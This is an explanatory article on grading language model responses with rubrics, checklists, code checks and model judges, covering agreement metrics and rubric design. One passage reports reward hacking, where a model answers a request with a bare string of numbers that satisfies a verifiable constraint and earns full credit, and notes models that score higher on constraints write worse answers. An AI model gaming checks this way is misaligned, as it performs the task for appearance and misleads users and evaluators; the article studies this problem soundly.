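# Grading language model outputs with rubrics: how automated graders check instructions with many constraints, and how far they can be trusted

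## What rubric grading is and why it is used

Rubric grading is a way of scoring the responses that a language model, the AI system behind a chatbot, gives to instructions. Someone splits an instruction into its separate requirements. A second language model decides whether the response meets each one, and a simple formula turns those decisions into a score. Developers use the scores to compare models and, increasingly, as the reward when they train one. In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call the method a prevailing paradigm for evaluating instruction following, which means how well a response does what the user asked.

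### A two-sentence example

Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *MCJudgeBench*, give a case small enough to take apart by hand. The instruction is to write two sentences without the letter "e", using correct grammar and real words. The response reads: "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." Three questions cover the instruction:

- Does the text consist of exactly two sentences? Yes.
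- Does it avoid the letter "e"? No. "Near", "lone" and "tree" all contain it.
- Is it grammatical, with real words? Yes.

A *constraint* is a requirement that the instruction places on the response. A *criterion* is a constraint rewritten as a question or statement that someone can judge met or not met. A *rubric* is the full set of criteria for one instruction, with any weights. A *checklist* is a rubric made only of yes-or-no questions, like this one. People wrote this checklist. A *generated checklist* is one that a language model writes from the instruction.

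The language model that decides whether the response meets a criterion is the *judge*, and its decision on one criterion for one response is a *verdict*. The answers above came from human annotators. Researchers check a judge's verdicts against such reference answers, called *gold labels*. If a judge missed the "e" in "near", "lone" and "tree" and answered yes to all three questions, two of its verdicts would be right and one wrong. Researchers can send the judge each question in its own call (*separate grading*) or all three in one call (*joint grading*). The judge, rubric, prompt and scoring rule together make up the *grader*.

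There are two common ways to turn the verdicts into a number. The *share-met score* is the fraction of criteria that the judge marks as met, here 2/3. The *all-met score* is 1 if the judge marks every criterion as met and 0 otherwise, so here it is 0. Almost any pair of English sentences would pass the first and third questions, so 2/3 looks generous for a response that failed the only hard part of the task. But the response would also have scored 0 if it had failed every criterion. The gap between the two scores widens as rubrics grow. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a benchmark with 10 to 40 criteria per prompt, the strongest model satisfied every criterion on only 40.4% of prompts.

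### Checking constraints with code

Rubric grading draws on two older methods. The first uses no judge. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) collected 25 types of constraint that a short program can verify, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword, a ban on commas, or output in JSON, a standard data format. Their benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts, each containing one or more of these constraints. A one-line program could answer the letter "e" question at no cost and would give the same answer every time.

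An exact-match check can fail a response that any reader would pass. If an instruction requires an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting symbols break the match. Zhou and colleagues added a loose check that tests eight versions of each response, covering every combination of keeping or removing the formatting marks, the first line and the last line. It counts the constraint as met if any version passes. This check accepts the email, but it can also wrongly pass a response that exceeds its word limit, because removing the first line can bring it under the limit. The loose check changed the results only slightly. GPT-4, the stronger of the two models in the study, satisfied every constraint on 76.9% of prompts under the strict check and 79.3% under the loose one.

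The main problem with checkable constraints is that they leave out much of what people want from a piece of writing. Zhou and colleagues excluded requests such as a funny tone because the standard for meeting them is unclear, and many other things people want have similarly unclear standards. A successor benchmark, IFBench, added new checkable constraints. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced IFBench, found that most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints. It also acknowledges that many constraints users set in practice have no easily verifiable answer, and that its own constraints can seem contrived.

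A response can also pass every check and be worthless. Mehta and colleagues point out that incoherent nonsense passes IFEval, a test from 2023, so long as it avoids, say, commas and the letter "c". Current models do something close to this. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request on its own, and three strong judges rated the quality of its answer 9.33 out of 10 on average. When they added the constraint that the response contain exactly five numbers, the model's entire answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". IFBench's code gave this answer full credit, while the judges' rating fell to 2.00.

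An odd constraint will naturally lower quality somewhat, but a rule about five numbers leaves plenty of room for an explanation. The problem also went beyond this one response. Across the frontier models that Yoon and colleagues tested, those with higher constraint scores tended to write worse answers to the underlying request. The program checked the constraints correctly in every case, but its designers had not built it to check whether the response answered the request.

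Code checks remain useful inside a larger grader. For instance, *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) combines constraints that code can verify with others that need a judge, and also assesses the main task.

### Asking a judge for one overall opinion

The other older method is to show a judge the whole response and ask for a rating, or to show it two responses and ask which is better. A judge can assess tone, relevance and good sense, which code cannot. But it gives only a single number or preference. If a judge gives the fox and the pond 7 out of 10, the score doesn't show whether the judge missed the letter "e" or noticed it and chose not to deduct points.

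A single opinion is also easy to sway. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built a test of this called LLMBar, which has 419 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response follows the instruction and the other departs from it. In 319 adversarial pairs, the wrong response tends to be the more attractive one. To make some of these pairs, they took an instruction and found a second one that was similar but clearly different. A weak model answered the original instruction, and a stronger writer answered the second. The stronger writer's response was fluent and well organised, but it didn't follow the original instruction.

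People had little difficulty with the pairs. Two experts who had not worked on them agreed with each other on 95% of a sample from the adversarial set. The best judge, GPT-4 with an elaborate prompt, chose correctly 82.8% of the time, compared with 73.1% with a plain prompt and 50% for guessing. Judges built on several weaker models did worse than guessing. Zeng and colleagues had kept the pairs that fooled ChatGPT, so the set was certain to be hard for ChatGPT in particular. These models and figures are long out of date.

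In that study, asking GPT-4 to reason before choosing lowered its accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 80.8% to 76.6% when the prompt already contained some general rules for judging. The written reasoning often favoured the more polished response. Accuracy rose slightly, from 80.8% to 82.0%, when GPT-4 first listed what a good answer to the particular instruction would need and then used the list to compare the two responses. Such a list is similar to a rubric, though the judge still gave only one overall verdict.

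### Splitting the instruction into questions

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) still uses a judge, but has it answer yes-or-no questions about each response. The benchmark has 500 instructions and 2,250 of these questions. A typical hard instruction, which is split into eight questions, requires ten one-sentence hotel reviews, half positive and half negative, each starting with "CUSTOMER" and a number, followed by a two-sentence summary. Code could answer some of the questions, such as whether each review has the right prefix, but a reader has to judge whether the summary captures the overall sentiment. If even one review runs to two sentences, the answer to the question about length is "no".

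The score is the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio, or DRFR:

DRFR = (Σᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ) / (Σᵢ mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the number of criteria for instruction i, and rᵢⱼ is 1 if the response to instruction i meets criterion j and 0 if it does not. For a single instruction, the DRFR is the same as the share-met score. Over many instructions, it pools all the criteria, so a long rubric counts for more than a short one. For example, if the fox response meets two of its three criteria and a set of hotel reviews meets all eight of its criteria, the DRFR for the two is 10/11, or 0.91. Averaging their share-met scores would give 0.83.

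Splitting the assessment into questions seems to help experts agree. Qin and colleagues had three experts assess five models' responses to 50 instructions, first with an overall rating from 1 to 5 and then by answering the questions. For each method, the researchers worked out which of two models had done better on each instruction, or whether the two had tied, and measured how far the experts agreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.284 with the overall ratings and 0.532 with the questions. This is a large gain, but the agreement is still only moderate. Some of the gain may also come from the experts having already read everything once, since they always gave the overall rating first.

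The method was also accurate and cheap, which helps explain why it spread. GPT-4 matched the experts' majority answer 89% of the time, compared with 84% for crowd workers voting in groups of three. The study estimated that the experts' labour cost $1,416, while the GPT-4 run cost $19.40.

### Measuring whether a judge is right

How impressive 89% is depends on how many of the criteria the responses had actually met, which was probably most of them. When GPT-4 later graded six models on the full benchmark, it judged that they met between 78% and 89% of the criteria. A judge that answered "yes" to every question might therefore have scored nearly as well.

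Most criteria are usually met. In the collection that supplied the fox example, the gold label is a plain "yes" for 555 of 653 criteria, or 85%. Suppose two judges grade 100 criteria in the same proportion, with 85 met and 15 violated. The first judge always says yes. The second, the ordinary judge, recognises 75 of the 85 met criteria and catches 10 of the 15 violations. Both are right 85 times out of 100, so they have the same accuracy, even though the first is useless because it never catches a violation.

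Measuring accuracy separately on met and violated criteria avoids this problem. *Pass recall* is the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met, which is 75/85, or 88%, for the ordinary judge. *Violation recall* is the share of violated criteria that it marks as violated, which is 10/15, or 67%. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two, 77%. The always-yes judge has a pass recall of 100% and a violation recall of 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

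*F1* is a common alternative. For one class, it combines the share of that class that the judge finds with the share of the judge's picks that are correct. With only two classes, it equals 2C/(2C + E), where C is the number of correct picks for that class and E is the total number of errors the judge makes. If the class is "met", the useless always-yes judge scores 170/(170 + 15), or 0.92, which is higher than the ordinary judge's 150/(150 + 15), or 0.91. If the class is "violated", the always-yes judge scores 0 and the ordinary judge scores 0.57. Macro-F1, the average over the two classes, reduces this problem, but it still shifts with the mix of met and violated criteria.

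*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the expected agreement, divided by 1 minus the expected agreement. Of the ordinary judge's 100 verdicts, 80 are yes, and 85 of the gold labels are yes. Two unrelated raters with those rates would agree by chance on 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71 of the criteria. The judge's observed agreement is 0.85, so its kappa is (0.85 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71), or 0.48. The always-yes judge has an expected agreement of 0.85, equal to its observed agreement, so its kappa is 0.

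*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from pooling both raters' labels and pairing them at random. For the ordinary judge, the observed disagreement is 0.15 and the expected disagreement is 0.29, so alpha is also 0.48. Alpha is useful because it works with any number of raters and with missing labels.

| Measure | Always-yes judge | Ordinary judge |
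|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Pass recall | 100% | 88% |
| Violation recall | 0% | 67% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 77% |
| F1 for "met" | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| F1 for "violated" | 0 | 0.57 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.48 |
| Alpha | −0.08 | 0.48 |

Kappa and alpha suit cases where two people label the same criteria and neither is the authority, which is how researchers check the quality of their gold labels. They are less suited to evaluating a judge, because they can fall even when the judge gets no worse. If the ordinary judge grades a set where 98% of the criteria are met, with the same two recalls as before, its kappa drops from 0.48 to 0.15 while its balanced accuracy stays at 77%.

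Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a further reason to prefer that measure. Suppose a system truly meets a share x of its criteria. The judge will report

reported share = pass recall × x + (1 − violation recall) × (1 − x)

because it passes most of the met criteria and wrongly passes some of the violated ones. Compare two systems under this formula, and the reported gap between them equals the true gap multiplied by (pass recall + violation recall − 1), which is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. For the ordinary judge the multiplier is 0.55. Systems that truly meet 90% and 80% of their criteria come out about 5.5 points apart where they should be 10 apart. With the always-yes judge the multiplier is 0 and every system ties.

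In a simulation with 100,000 rounds, Collot and colleagues chose among three made-up judges by different measures. In 75% of rounds, choosing by balanced accuracy identified the judge that was best at ranking systems, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. They drew the judges' error rates at random, so about half were worse than guessing, and the margins might differ for a realistic shortlist. Balanced accuracy also treats a missed violation and a false alarm as equally bad, which not every user will want.

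### Rubric, verdicts and ranking

A good balanced accuracy shows that the judge answers the rubric's questions well, but not that those questions are the right ones. Mehta and colleagues describe a user who asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A rubric that took the request at face value would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary. The judge could apply it correctly every time, with perfect kappa against the gold labels, and the score would still favour the wrong response. The gold labels cannot reveal this problem because the annotators answered the same misguided questions.

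The multiplier above assumes that the judge makes the same errors on every system. If it doesn't, the total can rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose system A truly meets 80% of its criteria and system B meets 75%. The ordinary judge would report 77% for A and 75% for B, which narrows the gap but keeps the order right. If B writes so smoothly that the judge catches only 40% of its violations instead of 67%, B's reported score rises to 81%, above A's 77%. LLMBar's polished wrong answers are a reason to take this possibility seriously.

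The InFoBench experiment shows that mostly accurate verdicts can produce unreliable rankings even without such a bias. GPT-4's verdicts were 89% accurate. But when Qin and colleagues used them to decide which of two models had done better on an instruction, or whether the models had tied, the result matched the experts' only 59% of the time. GPT-4's verdicts and the experts picked opposite winners in only 3% of cases. In the other 38%, GPT-4's verdicts produced a winner where the experts had a tie, or a tie where they had a winner. One wrong verdict can cause this when an instruction has only a handful of criteria. Averaging over many instructions can reduce these errors if they fall evenly on the systems being compared.

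## Writing criteria that a judge can check

Suppose the owner of a café gives a language model this instruction:

> Write an email to the staff. We're closing from Monday 1 March to Friday 5 March because the boiler failed its inspection. Keep it calm and under 150 words. Use bullet points for what they need to do by Sunday night: empty the fridges, take home anything personal and hand in their keys. Don't name Dan, who forgot to book the service. If you mention pay, tell staff to ask Priya.

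The first step in writing a rubric is to list the constraints in the instruction. There are six here: the dates, the tone, the length, the bulleted tasks, leaving out Dan's name, and the rule about pay. It is less clear whether the email has to mention the boiler, because the owner may want the staff to know the reason or may only be explaining the situation to the model. If nobody can ask the owner, it is safer to leave the boiler out of the rubric than to mark down a good email for not mentioning it.

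The next step is to add criteria for constraints that the instruction clearly implies. Surge AI's *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* gives the example of a restaurant schedule for a team in which some people observe religious dietary rules. Those employees shouldn't prepare pork, even if the instruction doesn't say so. In the café email, "a colleague forgot to book the service" would leave out Dan's name and still embarrass him, so the rubric needs a criterion about blame. It is easy to add too many of these criteria. A friendly sign-off would be nice, but the rubric shouldn't require one, because the owner didn't ask for it and a competent assistant might leave it out.

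The third step is to split compound criteria. "Does the email list the three tasks as bullet points with the Sunday deadline?" contains five requirements. If the email leaves out one task, a strict judge will say no and a lenient one may say yes, but neither answer shows what was missing. In training, a model can also learn to satisfy only the easy part of such a question.

The fourth step is to use code to check anything countable, such as the word limit. The fifth is to phrase the remaining questions so that "yes" means success. If the email must not name Dan, "Does the email name Dan?" would award a point for a failure unless the scoring is reversed. Some rubrics include criteria that describe faults and give them negative weights. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this in a benchmark of 101 research tasks with 2,593 criteria, all written by people. The last step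 is to add a short example of a pass and a fail wherever a question calls for subjective judgment.

| First draft | What goes wrong | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Is the email short? | The judge has to guess the limit | Code: the body has fewer than 150 words |
| Does the email mention 1 March and 5 March? | An email saying that the café is open on those days passes | Does the email say that the café will be closed from Monday 1 March to Friday 5 March? |
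| Does the email name Dan? | "Yes" means failure, and "a colleague forgot" goes unnoticed | Code: the name "Dan" does not appear. Judge: Does the email avoid blaming a member of staff? (Pass: "The boiler failed its inspection." Fail: "Someone forgot to book the service.") |
| Is the tone appropriate? | "Appropriate" could mean many things | Is the tone calm? (Pass: "We expect to reopen on Saturday." Fail: "This is a disaster for all of us.") |
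| Does the email tell staff to ask Priya about pay? | An email that never mentions pay fails | Does the email either leave out pay or tell staff to contact Priya about it? |

Some evidence supports the short examples. Sharma and colleagues compared their criteria with and without a few illustrative words in brackets, and measured how well a judge's yes-or-no verdicts matched those of experts. The examples raised macro-F1 by 0.012 to 0.028 for all three research systems whose reports they graded. When a language model expanded the criteria with its own qualifications and examples, macro-F1 fell by about 0.2.

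The same study supports yes-or-no questions over ones that allow partial credit. Macro-F1 was between 0.72 and 0.76 with two possible verdicts, and between 0.53 and 0.57 when the judge could also answer "partially satisfied". Some of that drop would be expected from any judge, since a third option adds more ways to be wrong.

### How finely to split

The repaired café rubric has 11 criteria: the closure dates, the tone, the length, the use of bullets, each of the three tasks, the Sunday deadline, Dan's name, blame, and pay. Five of the 11 come from a single sentence about what to do before Sunday night. An email whose only error is saying the café will be open that week has a share-met score of 10/11, or 0.91, even though the whole staff would turn up to a closed café. Splitting a constraint into several criteria gives it more influence on the score, whether or not the writer intended that.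 Weights can correct this. If the dates count five times as much as any other criterion, the same email scores 10/15, or 0.67.

Splitting the dates further would make the problem worse. Suppose the grader checks separately whether the email mentions a closure, 1 March and 5 March. "We're open as usual from 1 to 5 March and closed on Saturday" would pass all three checks. Mehta and colleagues propose *maximum viable atomicity*, which means that each criterion should test the smallest unit that still means something. They argue that if rubric writers literally follow the usual advice to test one thing per criterion, responses that are confidently wrong but look like the right answer get credit. A criterion is too small if a response could meet it and still get that part of the task wrong.

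The right size for a criterion also depends on the judge. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which a rubric-writing model learned to produce precise, narrow criteria when its judge had only 1.7 billion parameters. With larger judges, of up to 32 billion parameters, it could get by with vague criteria, and the models trained on them were worse.

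Splitting a rubric into smaller criteria may do little by itself to make judges more consistent. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges score news summaries and medical conversations, first with the original rubric and then with the same rubric split into a list of smaller criteria. Krippendorff's alpha among the judges fell slightly, from 0.577 to 0.556 on the summaries and from 0.375 to 0.358 on the conversations. The judges still gave one score at the end, so the experiment tested the effect of reading a longer rubric, not of giving separate verdicts.

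### Testing each criterion on the judge

A judge can misapply a criterion that looks clear to its author, so Mehta and colleagues test each one before using it. The author grades a reference response by hand and checks that the judge gives the same verdict. If it doesn't, the author looks for ambiguous wording and rewrites it. Then the author edits the response so that the correct verdict flips, and checks that the judge's verdict flips too. For the café, the author could change "closed" to "open" in a correct email. This should change the verdict on the dates and leave the other ten the same.

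One of their criteria asked a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge objected to the phrase "his heart". The author changed the criterion to specify poetic alliteration, the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds, and the judge then gave the right verdict both when the criterion was met and when it wasn't. They also advise including the correct answer in any factual criterion. "Does the email give the right dates?" makes the judge find the dates itself, while the repaired version in the table supplies the dates to check the email against.

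The flip test takes only two calls per criterion and can expose a judge whose verdicts barely depend on the response. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on 493 pairs of medical answers, in which one answer was meant to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it. The judge's verdict flipped as it should have in only 37.7% of pairs. When the answer stayed the same and the criterion was reversed, the verdict flipped in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. Another small model wrote the altered answers and criteria, so some of the pairs were probably faulty, and a current frontier judge should do much better.

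Anchoring this process to a person's answer matters. Han and Kim tried a version without one, in which a model rewrote the criteria their five judges disagreed on most. On the news summaries, agreement among the judges (alpha) rose by 0.069, but their agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change (−0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021).

Mehta and colleagues used their rules to build ComplexConstraints, which has a public benchmark of 75 prompts with 1,559 criteria and a separate training set of 1,000 prompts. Domain experts wrote the prompts and criteria, and a second expert reviewed them. Business writing and scheduling make up 61% of the training set. The best all-met score on the benchmark rose from 40.4% in June 2026 to 73.7% in early December, when Surge AI's *Benchmarks* page ranked Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen first.

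Mehta and colleagues also used the rubrics as a reward to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 900 of the prompts. Its average share-met score on prompts held back from training rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, about level with a model roughly 60 times its size that had not had this training. It also gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and 10.1 points on MultiChallenge, two benchmarks with other rubrics. MultiChallenge is the more independent test, because Surge AI helped Meta build AdvancedIF. These results, from a single training run, show that carefully written rubrics can train a model. But Mehta and colleagues did not compare these rubrics with ones written without the flip test or the atomicity rule, so we don't know how much each principle contributes.

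### Measuring the effect of changes to a rubric

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested several of these choices in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. They used two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, to judge two kinds of material. The first was school essays on three topics, which people had marked both overall and separately for qualities such as organisation and word choice, 13 in all. The second was the set of InFoBench responses that experts had graded both overall and question by question.

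They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. It is the number of response pairs that the judge and the people put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. A tau of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they have no relationship. The judges' scores were averages weighted by probability, so a judge that put a 70% chance on "yes" gave a score of 0.7 for that question.

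On the essays, the two judges responded differently to almost every change:

- **Examples and context.** Huynh and colleagues added background on how the human markers had worked and three marked essays. With GPT-4o, agreement rose on all 13 qualities, by 0.05 on average. With Llama, it clearly rose on two and clearly fell on three. They made both additions at once, so the results don't show which one mattered.
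- **Separate calls.** Llama agreed better with people on 11 of the 13 qualities when each had its own call, and was never clearly worse. GPT-4o was better on six and worse on four.
- **Complexity.** The overall rubric for the first topic was the most complicated, and GPT-4o's tau with it was only 0.437. Splitting it and adding the examples gave values between 0.472 and 0.554. On the other two topics, which had simpler rubrics, splitting brought no consistent gain. Huynh and colleagues conclude that splitting helps when the overall judgment is complex. Llama doesn't fit this account. Its tau with the complicated rubric was 0.576, higher than for any of the split versions.

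The number of examples had a fairly small effect. The original overall rubrics came with 10 to 18 marked essays. Cutting these to three lowered GPT-4o's tau on the first two topics (from 0.437 to 0.387 and from 0.695 to 0.687) but raised it on the third (from 0.629 to 0.644). Only the examples for the first two topics had included explanations of the marks, so the explanations may have been the useful part.

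The instruction-following results are more relevant to rubric grading, and less flattering to it.

| Rubric | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Overall rating with three examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |
| Split, one question per call | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Split, one question per call, with three examples | 0.471 | 0.426 |
| Split, all questions in one call | 0.167 | 0.166 |

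With all the questions in one call, both judges leaned heavily towards "yes" and agreement fell sharply. Examples seemed to help the overall ratings, though the gain was not statistically significant, and they did almost nothing for the split questions, probably because they came from other instructions. For instance, a question about whether every chapter in a list had a description was paired with an example about tables of landmarks and rocks. On the essays, by contrast, the examples were answers to the same essay question. A passing and a failing example written for the specific criterion, as in the café rubric, should be more useful than a general demonstration.

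In the table, splitting seems to make a judge worse. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the overall rows use the experts' ratings as the standard and the split rows use the experts' answers to the questions. But Huynh and colleagues also compared the split verdicts with the experts' overall ratings, and splitting still scored lower, at 0.474 against 0.536 for GPT-4o and 0.421 against 0.470 for Llama.

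The experts' answers to the individual questions matched their own overall ratings with a tau of only about 0.54. The share-met score counts every question equally, while a person giving one rating may care much more about some failures than others. A split rubric is still better for finding which constraint a model missed. But if the score is supposed to reflect overall quality, the criteria need weights that have been checked against people's ratings.

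Better wording also can't resolve disagreements between people. When all three experts gave a response the same overall rating, GPT-4o's tau was 0.792. It fell to 0.559 when only two agreed and to 0.220 when none did.

### Combining code and a judge

Code works well for constraints that a person could check by counting or searching, such as the number of bullets or a fixed opening, but it has to be run on the right part of the response. If the response begins "Here's your email:", those words should not count towards the café owner's word limit.

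Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, built an early grader that combines code with a language model judge. Their benchmark, ComplexBench, has 1,150 instructions and 5,306 yes-or-no questions. For each question that code can answer, a language model extracts the relevant part of the response, and a short program then checks it. The judge, GPT-4, answers the other questions directly.

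On the questions suited to code, the mixed grader agreed with people 95.4% of the time, compared with 82.0% for GPT-4 alone. These were only 17% of the questions in the test, so overall agreement rose only from 85.6% to 87.8%. The gain will be larger for instructions full of formatting rules, and there may be no gain when the criteria are about quality. Han and Kim gave a model four simple programs, such as a check for repeated phrases, and 75 criteria for summaries, medical advice and conversation, and the model found no criterion that any of the programs could replace.

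One constraint can need both code and a judge. Code can confirm that "Dan" does not appear if it searches for the whole word, since a search for the letters alone would also flag "attendance". Only a judge can tell whether the email blames him without naming him.

### Conditional and dependent criteria

The rule about pay applies only if the email mentions pay. Suppose the email doesn't, and the criterion reads "If the email mentions pay, does it tell staff to contact Priya?" Some judges will say yes because the email didn't break the rule, and others will say no because it doesn't tell staff to contact Priya. General instructions to the judge can make this worse. The InFoBench rules, which Huynh and colleagues gave to their judges, require a "no" when the text offers no information for answering the question, so a judge that followed them would fail an email for correctly leaving out pay.

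The repaired criterion in the table removes the doubt by naming both ways to pass. Another option is to let the judge answer "not applicable" and leave that criterion out of the score. If the condition doesn't apply and the email meets eight of the other ten criteria, the first method counts the extra criterion as a pass and gives 9/11, or 0.82, while the second gives 8/10, or 0.80. The difference is small for one email, but the first method adds a lot of easy points over a large benchmark with many conditions that rarely apply.

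Some conditional instructions give enough information for the rubric's author to work out in advance which branch applies. In one ComplexBench example, the model must describe the *Mona Lisa* in English if the painting contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. The painting contains no animal, so the author can just ask whether the description is in Chinese.

A benchmark also needs several versions of each conditional instruction, so that each branch is correct in at least one. Wen and colleagues found that when their annotators wrote two-branch instructions, the first branch was correct about 70% of the time, so a model that always took the first branch would have done well. They wrote extra versions to balance the branches. When conditions were nested, GPT-4 got every question right across all versions of an instruction in only 14.9% of cases.

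Criteria can also depend on each other. If a response describes the *Mona Lisa* in English, it may still earn points for being accurate and well organised, although the user asked for something else. In ComplexBench, a "no" on one question turns every question that depends on it into a "no":

final verdict on q = verdict on q AND the verdicts on every question that q depends on

The same rule covers tasks in which a later step builds on an earlier one. Wen and colleagues tested the rule on 500 pairs of responses that people had judged, choosing the better response or a tie. The grader matched their judgment on 61.4% of pairs with the rule and 57.4% without it, a difference of 20 pairs. GPT-4 matched their judgment on 51.2% of pairs when asked for a single score from 1 to 10.

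The rule also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If four questions depend on a fifth and the judge wrongly answers "no" to the fifth, the response can lose five points for one error. Questions that others depend on should therefore be worded most carefully and, where possible, checked by code.

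## Whether checklists written by a model improve evaluation

People wrote most of the rubrics described so far, and writing them is slow. A language model can write a checklist for any instruction in seconds, so many graders now use generated checklists. Their use rests on the claim that a judge's grades will match people's more closely with a generated checklist than without one.

Testing whether a model-written checklist improves evaluation means keeping the judge, the responses and the human labels the same, and changing only whether the judge has the checklist. Many papers on generated checklists don't make this comparison. Some report that a judge with a checklist agrees well with people, but not how well the same judge agrees with them without one. Others show only that one way of writing checklists works better than another.

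### How a generated checklist could help

The usual method takes two calls. In the first, a model reads the instruction and writes a handful of yes-or-no questions about its requirements. In the second, the judge answers the questions about a response and then scores it, or picks the better of two responses. For the café email, the model might write "Does the email give the closure dates?" and "Does the email avoid naming Dan?"

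A judge that gives only an overall opinion has to identify the requirements and check them at the same time. With the checklist, it has to look for Dan's name even if the email is charming. A stronger model can also write the checklist, so that the judge only has to answer narrow questions. The stronger model needs to run only once per instruction, because the same checklist covers every response.

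Whether a checklist improves evaluation depends on the model that writes it. The model has to find the requirements that matter, add none of its own, and write questions whose answers differ between good and bad responses.

Early systems differed in how much of the checklist writing they left to the model. In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) started with qualities that people had chosen, such as the fluency of a summary. They split each quality into yes-or-no questions, added variations, filtered the result, and scored a response by its share of yes answers. They reported a strong correlation with human ratings across 12 judge models. WildBench, a 2024 benchmark modelled on real user requests, left the choice of criteria to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which wrote five to ten questions for each task. In RocketEval (2025), a strong model writes the checklist and small, cheap models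 answer it. According to *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025), RocketEval also reweights the questions before computing the final score. *AutoChecklist* (2026), a software package, offers ten ready-made configurations of these methods, which differ, for example, in whether the generator sees a reference response and whether the questions have weights.

### Eight judges with and without checklists

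Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, made the direct comparison. They had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways:

- **Baseline:** the prompt asks for precise yes-or-no questions that cover the instruction and leave out anything not clearly relevant. This gave just under five questions on average.
- **Specify:** the prompt also tells the model to consider what a right answer would contain. For the derivative of 2x² + 5x, the baseline asks whether the response applied the power rule correctly, while this version asks whether it reached 4x + 5.
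- **Half length:** half as many questions as the baseline.
- **Extra length:** one and a half times as many.
- **Self-refine:** the model rates and criticises its own baseline checklist, then rewrites it.
- **Ticking:** the prompt comes from TICK, a 2024 method, and asks for two to eight questions.

The judges were GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In one task, they picked the better response in each of 885 pairs from an extended version of LLMBar. In the other, they rated 250 InFoBench responses from 1 to 5, and Furuhashi and colleagues compared these ratings with the average of three experts' ratings. Each judge evaluated every pair or response ten times. For the pairs, the researchers swapped the order of the responses in half of the runs and took a majority vote. Judges without a checklist still wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which made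 them a reasonable baseline.

On the pairs, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. This is the study's best evidence that checklists help, although the small judges gained only slightly. On the ratings, each judge got both its best and its worst result with a checklist, so a checklist from a poorly chosen generator could give worse results than no checklist.

No checklist generator was best for every judge on both tasks. Specify worked best for GPT-4o on both the pairs and the ratings. Llama 3.1 8B did best with Ticking on the pairs and with Specify on the ratings. Self-refine was the best method for two judges on the pairs and three on the ratings, but it was the worst for GPT-4o on the pairs.

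Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using checklists only where the judge seemed unsure. They first ran each judge ten times without a checklist. If it preferred response A in seven runs and response B in three, its inconsistency was 3. They then used the checklist only for pairs that reached a threshold, which they set between 1 and 5. For the ratings, they measured inconsistency by the standard deviation of the ten scores. They tested 48 combinations of eight judges and six generators on each task. Selective use brought a statistically significant gain in 20 of the 48 on the pairs and in none on the ratings.

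Chance alone would produce only two or three significant results out of 48, so the effect on the pairs is probably real. But all 20 significant gains came from four of the eight judges. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B improved with all six generators, Qwen2.5 7B with five and Qwen2.5 32B with three. Trying five thresholds also made it more likely that selective use would do better by chance.

The selective method adds a checklist only when a judge's verdicts are inconsistent, so it misses errors that the judge makes consistently. For example, a judge may accept a polished wrong answer in every run. The method also requires several runs without the checklist to decide whether to use it, which removes much of the saving from a cheap judge.

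### Valid questions that lower agreement

To find out which questions helped, Furuhashi and colleagues removed them one at a time and checked whether the average score from Qwen2.5 7B moved towards or away from the human score. They did this separately for checklists that had helped and those that had hurt. In those that had hurt, about 40% of the questions lowered agreement with people, most of them only a little.

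They then read the 204 questions that had done the most harm. They judged 87% to be reasonable for the instruction, and of those, 77% matched questions that people had written for the same task. Overall, about two-thirds of the generated questions they compared with InFoBench's human-written checklists had a match. The questions that only people had written were more often about output format.

Furuhashi and colleagues suggest that the human scores may be part of the problem. The three experts' ratings correlated at only 0.353 on the easier InfoBench instructions and 0.519 on the harder ones. If an expert overlooks a missing detail and gives a response a 5, a question that correctly catches the omission will look harmful because it moves the judge's score away from the expert's.

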